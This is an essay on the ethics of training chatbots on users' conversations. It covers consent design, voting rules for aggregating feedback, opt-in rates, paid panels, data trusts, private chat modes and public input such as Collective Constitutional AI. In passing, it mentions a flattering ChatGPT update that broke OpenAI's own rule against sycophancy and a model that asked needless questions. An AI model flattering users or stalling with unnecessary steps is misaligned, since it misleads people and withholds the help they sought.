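Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same 23 people's rankings. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, which leaves B as the winner.

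The result can also depend on which answers the company offers. If none of the 1,000 users opts out, 56 percent prefer the cautious answer to the brief one. The company could then add a third answer, a slightly clumsier copy of the brief one that everybody ranks just below the original. The cautious answer would beat each of the others 56 percent of the time. The brief answer would beat the cautious one 44 percent of the time and its copy 100 percent of the time, an average of 72 percent. The Borda count would therefore put the brief answer first, although most people would still prefer the cautious one. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical problem for reward models.

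Someone has to choose the rule, the voters and the options before a vote, so the vote can't authorise those choices. Gabriel worries about the same regress. Voting can still be useful, and an openly chosen rule is better than one that nobody noticed. Fairness also doesn't settle whether everyone's vote should count equally. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that more experienced evaluators might deserve greater weight, and pharmacists would be obvious candidates on questions about skipped doses. The company would have to defend that decision openly, whereas at present the users who press the feedback button most often get the extra weight.

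Consent has a small role in social choice. Jurors should agree to take part, and people still have a claim over any of their conversations that the developer uses. The result could be legitimate even for people who took no part, if the jury represented them, so Tomas's consent would be unnecessary and Irene's would have no special importance.

### Rules that people could accept

Gabriel puts more weight on public justification. He argues that people will always disagree about morality, so anyone who builds a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology imposes it on everyone who rejects it. He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept for their own reasons, just as many religious and secular traditions accept human rights.

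He also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be either Irene or Tomas would probably accept a little annoyance to avoid a dangerous mistake, so she would want the chatbot to mention the pharmacist when stopping a tablet could do harm. She would have no such reason to want the warning after every question about vitamins. The experiment makes her consider Tomas, which giving a thumbs-down does not, but it won't settle the exact wording.

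This kind of agreement is hypothetical. It shows at most that people would have good reason to accept a rule, which Simmons would not call consent. Gabriel similarly distinguishes principles that are justified from principles that people have actively endorsed. He thinks voting and public discussion can supply the endorsement, and that this makes principles binding in a way that good reasons alone do not. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise argues that principles for AI are legitimate only if people's right to speak about and influence them is recognised first.

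Existing AI principles don't meet that standard. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI principles. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. The documents largely agreed on words such as "fairness" but disagreed about what those words required.

Even so, outsiders can hold a company to a rule it has published. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. Critics could therefore say that OpenAI had broken its own rule, which is a stronger complaint than disliking the model. On this account, the company can use ratings to check whether a rule works, but not to replace the rule without saying so. Irene's consent covers the use of her rating, but the company still has to justify the rule with reasons that Tomas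 could accept too.

### The company's own product

A company could also argue that it needs no mandate, because it built the chatbot with its own money and people are free not to use it. Feedback is then market research, and Irene's thumbs-down doesn't bind the company any more than a diner's comment card binds the chef. This position at least makes clear that the company decides. A market also has an advantage over voting because it doesn't have to produce a single winner. One company could sell a blunt chatbot and another a cautious one without anyone being outvoted.

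Consent matters more on this account than on the others, but mainly the consent of the person who uses the product. Tomas accepts the company's design choices by choosing its chatbot, provided he knows roughly what he is getting. He doesn't need a say in how it was made. The company still needs permission, or some other justification, to use Irene's conversation, just as a novelist can write what she likes but isn't free to print her neighbour's letters.

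The argument works well for qualities customers can judge, such as tone, humour and answer length, but badly for a missing warning, because Tomas can't compare products on advice he doesn't know he should have received. The right to design a product also doesn't normally include a right to make it dangerous. For example, a carmaker can choose the shape of the seats without consulting anyone, but it has to fit brakes.

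The argument also depends on real alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate AI systems to a group of friends who can't agree on dinner and split up between restaurants. They point out that splitting up isn't always possible, for instance if a national government adopts one system for all its citizens. Tomas is in a similar position if his clinic picked the chatbot for him. In that case, the company can't rely on his choice of product, because he never made one, and Irene's agreement to share her conversation can't substitute for his choice.

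## What would a better-justified practice look like?

A company could better justify training on chats by getting clearer permission from people like Irene. It could also give people like Tomas some influence over how its models behave. Most available designs help with only one of these.

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, with equal yes and no buttons | Silence no longer counts as agreement | Fewer contributors, who may be less typical |
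| A request when the user rates an answer | A rating can't release a whole chat unnoticed | An extra click and fewer ratings |
| Separate choices for safety, skills and preferences | Users can share a question but withhold their opinion | More to read, and more record-keeping for the company |
| Yearly renewal | Forgotten permissions lapse | More interruptions |
| A paid panel | Contributors know what they are doing | Wages, and less natural conversations |
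| Duties and bans | They protect people who never open a settings menu | Models lose some useful data |
| Private modes | The company can't train on the chat | Lost features, and failures that are harder to spot |
| Data trusts | Users get an expert to bargain for them | They speak only for their members |
| Public input | People who contributed no data get a say | It is slow, and the company usually keeps the last word |

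### Asking people properly

Opt-in works best if refusing is as easy as agreeing. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) cites a small experiment with cookie banners. Participants agreed 55 percent of the time overall, but 77 percent when the banner had no button for refusing straight away.

The easiest improvement would be to ask for consent when the user rates an answer. When Irene presses thumbs-down, the company could show her what data it wants to collect and let her send only the rating, the rating and the answer she rated, or nothing. This would end the odd practice of letting a single click undo an earlier refusal.

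In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) recommends separate controls for safety, product analytics and training. The training control could sensibly be divided again for preference data, so that Irene could let a model practise on her question without having her irritation treated as a judgment of the answer. The company would have to label each conversation with its permitted uses and keep that label in every dataset made from the conversation. Some cases would still be hard to sort, because a user who marks down a dangerous answer gives evidence about both safety and preferences.

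Only consent should expire and need renewal. If refusals also expired, the company could keep asking until people gave in. Even reasonable requests can become tiresome, and Kraft and colleagues suggest that some iPhone users may have blocked all tracking requests because they were tired of answering them.

### How many people would say yes?

Apple made the best-measured change of this kind in April 2021. Before then, apps could track iPhone users across other companies' apps unless the user opted out. Since then, apps have had to ask first. Using data from an advertising platform, Kraft and colleagues found that the trackable share of Apple advertising traffic in the United States fell from 73 to 18 percent. The average fall across 19 countries was 46 percentage points.

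On the last day of the study, 36 percent of the people who saw the question had agreed. That is twice the headline figure of 18 percent, which also includes people who were never asked. Adults accounted for 93 percent of that day's traffic, and 54 percent of adult traffic came from people who hadn't blocked all requests. Apps had asked 93 percent of those people. Multiplying these three shares by the 36 percent who agreed gives about 17 percent.

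Later figures vary by source. *ATT opt-in rates*, from the ad measurement company Adjust, reports that 35 percent of people shown the prompt agreed in the second quarter of 2025, with rates of 50 percent in Brazil and 27 percent in Australia. IT Brief UK reports higher figures from AppsFlyer, another ad measurement company, including just under 51 percent in France and 47 percent in Germany.

The wording of a request also matters a great deal. Apple asks users of other companies' apps whether the app may "track" them, but its request for its own personalised advertising stresses the benefits. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users one of the two prompts in a survey. Of those shown the tracking prompt, 13 percent said they would opt in, compared with 25 percent of those shown Apple's own. The tracking prompt also made people more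 likely to believe, wrongly, that agreeing would reveal their location. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which lost advertising data through Apple's change, and the participants were making a hypothetical choice. Still, neither percentage can be treated as what users really want. A company testing several versions of a request should choose the one people understand best, even if another gets more agreement.

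We can't predict the opt-in rate for chatbots from any of this. People may be more willing to improve a tool they use than to help advertisers track them, or they may be more protective of their conversations. Anthropic used opt-in until 2025, so it could publish its own rate, which would be much more relevant.

### Who goes missing

Low participation does harm only if the people who agree differ from everyone else, but the company has little way of knowing whether they do. Suppose 56 percent of users prefer cautious medical answers. If 95 percent of users take part, the share among participants will be between about 54 and 59 percent, no matter who declines. If only 18 percent take part, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

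Medical research offers some evidence about who consents to having their data reused. de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies that reused patients' health records. Under opt-in, the people who agreed were more likely to be male, well educated and well off than those who didn't. One study tried both procedures with Australian parents, seeking consent to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the parents asked to opt in, 21 percent did, while 95.6 percent of those offered an opt-out left their children's records in.

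But across the studies that used opt-in, 84 percent of people agreed on average. The studies differed too much to explain the gap, but participation under opt-in can clearly be high. To correct for the remaining bias, a chatbot company would need to learn what the missing groups prefer, for example by paying a sample of them.

### Paying people to take part

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online research platform. An ethics board approved the project, and the participants gave informed consent. They first described themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Then they held conversations with some of 21 language models, rating each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers collected 8,011 conversations.

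Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to roughly £16,000, or £2 per conversation, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Pharmacists would charge far more, but a large AI company could easily afford a panel many times this size.

With a panel, a company can also see whose opinions a model reflects. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. When the researchers let 100 randomly chosen white Americans pick the model for everybody, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative 100 chose, though the population as a whole was not. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from anonymous accounts couldn't easily detect these differences.

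PRISM's conversations were less natural than Irene's. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two on their values and two on something controversial, and told the models to keep replies to about 50 words. Everyone spoke English, and most were used to paid online tasks. A participant who is paid £9 an hour and invents a question about dizziness isn't frightened, and won't find out the next morning whether the advice was good. OpenAI's models also ranked markedly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. The difference in topics may explain much of this, so a company relying on a panel would need to choose its tasks carefully.

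Paying people doesn't give them control over the result, either. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation "remains thin", because the people whose feedback makes these models work don't usually share in the profits.

### Rules that apply whatever users click

Some protections shouldn't depend on Irene choosing well. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Richards and Hartzog propose that companies trusted with people's data should not use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. A company would probably breach this duty if it ignored an opt-out because the user gave a thumbs-down, but probably not if it corrected a medical error with Irene's help.

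Lina Khan and David Pozen had already criticised a similar proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its shareholders profited from exploiting their data. Their doubt is a good reason to add specific bans, which leave less to the company's judgement. A duty owed to Irene could also leave out Tomas, unless it covered everyone who relies on the chatbot.

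The case for banning training on chats is clearest for children, because many are too young to give valid consent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026), a revised bill on young people's privacy, warns that training models on chats could seriously violate privacy, particularly when the chats contain sensitive information from minors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a separate bill, opens with a list of things chatbot providers may not do with data. One drawback of a ban on training with children's chats is that companies would need to work out who is a child, and strict age checks collect more personal information from everybody.

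Health data is a harder case, because Irene's conversation contains both a private medical problem and a useful correction. If no company could train on such chats, a later model might repeat the mistake about dehydration. But the public seems wary. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 45 percent thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29 percent accepted its use for training.

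Voluntary promises about health data can be unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a separate space for medical questions and said the company didn't train its "foundation models" on conversations there. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* ruled out training those models on data from connected health accounts, but said the company could use conversations that refer to the data to "improve our models", depending on the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* again says the company doesn't train foundation models on conversations that use connected records. These statements may be compatible if "our models" includes others besides foundation models, but few patients would work that out. A legal ban could set a single definition of the excluded uses for all companies.

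Where training remains lawful, the company can still filter out whatever it doesn't need. Alternatively, it can have a pharmacist write a new example of the same mistake, so that no real patient's words go into the training data. Filters will miss some details, so they work best with short storage periods and technical limits such as differential privacy.

### Conversations the company can't read

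Christakis's main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, starting with health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising. It would delete them quickly, stop human reviewers from routinely sampling them, and log any exceptional access. Ordinary temporary chats carry nothing over to later chats, but Sealed Mode could keep a health profile, separate from the rest of the service, so that Irene wouldn't have to list her tablets each time.

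People might use this mode to hide abuse, so Christakis would have the chatbot refuse unrelated requests in it, run narrow automated checks and allow human review in serious cases. He also wants some form of independent verification, since otherwise users would have only a privacy policy's promise that the mode is "sealed".

In May 2026 Meta announced something close to this for WhatsApp, called Incognito Chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works. The user's phone first checks that Meta's server is running the software version that Meta has published and outside auditors have reviewed. It then encrypts the message and sends it through another company's relay, which can identify the sender but can't read the message. A protected area of the server's hardware decrypts the message, generates and encrypts an answer, then erases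 both. Meta's staff and its other systems never have access to the text.

One audit found 28 problems, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. The protection still depends on the hardware, and researchers have found weaknesses in similar hardware. Users also lose their chat history, and Meta can no longer look for new kinds of failure. Christakis and Swire expect some improvements to become slower and less precise.

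A user who gets a bad answer can still report it, which sends that exchange to Meta. Ratings everywhere could sensibly work this way, because the company would receive a conversation only when a user deliberately shared it. But this wouldn't protect Tomas from the effects of training the model on other people's reports. And if the most careful users moved to private chats, the remaining data would reflect their preferences even less.

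### Giving other people a say

An individual user can't negotiate with a chatbot company, but a representative for a million users might be able to. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts, in which a trustee would have a duty to serve the members. People could choose between trusts with different aims. One trust might allow training on coding questions but not on medical chats, and employ someone to check that the company complied.

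A trust could also track changes to the terms that its members would never notice. But it would need money and access to the company's records, and the company would need some reason to deal with it. It would still leave out Tomas unless he joined.

Public input can include people who have never used a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) started with Anthropic's existing method of training a model to judge its own answers against a constitution. They invited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, to propose principles and vote on each other's. The participants cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the researchers had 275 statements.

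They didn't simply pick the most popular. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the rates of agreement in the groups:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

If 95 percent of one group and 78 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.74, just above the effective cut-off of 0.723. If 99 percent and 60 percent agree, the score is 0.59 and the statement fails, even though most people in both groups supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is partly fair, because the scoring protects a large dissenting group but does little for a small minority scattered across both groups.

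The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and one using Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. According to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic later drew on this work to add a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution.

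These results make public input look practical, but the researchers still made many of the important decisions. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote the first 21 statements, and left the model to settle conflicts between principles. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed the constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) points out too. A popular principle favouring clear, concise answers could still work against Tomas's warning about his tablets.

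OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to difficult requests. A model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements, and postponed or rejected other changes after an internal review. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

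The review had a reasonable purpose, because people ranking single replies may not consider the risk of large-scale manipulation. But it also meant that the public only advised OpenAI, which made the decisions. A company could give the public more authority by stating in advance which questions a panel would settle, and by publishing its reasons whenever it overruled the panel. Theories of legitimacy based on fair procedures or public reasons would support this more readily than collecting more thumbs-up ratings.

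### The developers' case for defaults

Companies have a serious argument for collecting chats by default. Real users bring problems that no panel would think of, in their own words. OpenAI writes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it plans to extend its tests with "cases uncovered through real-world use". The flaw that led Cursor's model to ask unnecessary questions was also found in live use. Safety systems especially need such data, since people planning harm won't volunteer it.

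This evidence supports looking at some real conversations more strongly than it supports training on everyone's. A company that notices its chatbot overlooks medicines can ask pharmacists to write better answers, or ask the affected users for permission to train on their chats. It can also train its safety filters on dangerous requests without using those chats for other training.

A large service seems likely to have enough data even if it uses only conversations from users who agree. If 18 percent of 100 million users agreed, the company would have 18 million contributors, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues improved several models with about 14,000 conversations. Data could be too scarce for rare languages, unusual illnesses and small developers. If 50 people had discussed a particular drug and 18 percent of them agreed, the company could use conversations from only nine.

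The argument that volunteers' data is unrepresentative is stronger, given what happened in the health studies, but the data companies collect by default is unrepresentative too. To show which source is better, a company could train separate copies of the same model on default data, volunteers' data and a paid panel's data, then test all three with a representative group of people. The companies' public explanations of their defaults include no such comparison. Meta's BlenderBot 3 results show that volunteers' data can be useful, but not that it is as good as data from everyone.

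### A better pop-up

A better version of the invented pop-up that Irene saw earlier would appear separately from any contract:

A better-justified practice would ask users whether their new chats may be used to train future models, and let them refuse without losing their chat history or any feature. The request would explain that staff and contractors may read some of the chats, that the company keeps them for up to one year, and that it tries to remove names and other private details but will miss some, which a model could repeat. It would also say that the chats may change the answers other people get, including advice they rely on, in ways the company can't predict exactly. Users would choose yes or no separately for training filters that detect dangerous requests, for teaching models new skills using their questions, and for learning which answers people prefer using their ratings and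 replies. A yes would last one year, and users could withdraw it at any time. The company would then delete their chats from its training data, but the request would make clear that it can't remove their effect from models it has already trained. The company would not knowingly train on chats about health or chats from under-18s, and users could contact it with questions before choosing.

Each choice would have two buttons of the same size, with neither selected. Closing the window would count as no. If Irene later pressed thumbs-down, a second message would let her choose whether to send the rating alone or with the answer, and would show her exactly what the company would receive.

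This version adds most of what the research rules require and the first version lacked, including the risks, the limits on confidentiality and someone to contact. It also gives people a reason to refuse, which companies rarely do. Every sentence would have to be true, so the company would need to build the separate datasets and the health filter before showing anyone the request.

Some users would still agree without reading the consent request. The company could estimate how many by asking a sample of those who agreed, a minute later, whether their chats might affect other people's answers. If most got it wrong, the company should rewrite the request and stop treating those users' agreement as informed consent. Even with a clearer request, though, users couldn't know what a future model will learn from their chats, or undo it afterwards.

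Irene also cannot consent for her son-in-law, so the company would have to remove what she wrote about his drinking, whichever buttons she chose. The pop-up at least tells her that people like Tomas exist. To give him any say in how firmly the chatbot warns him about his tablets, the company would have to ask him or someone who represents him, and be prepared to change the model in response.
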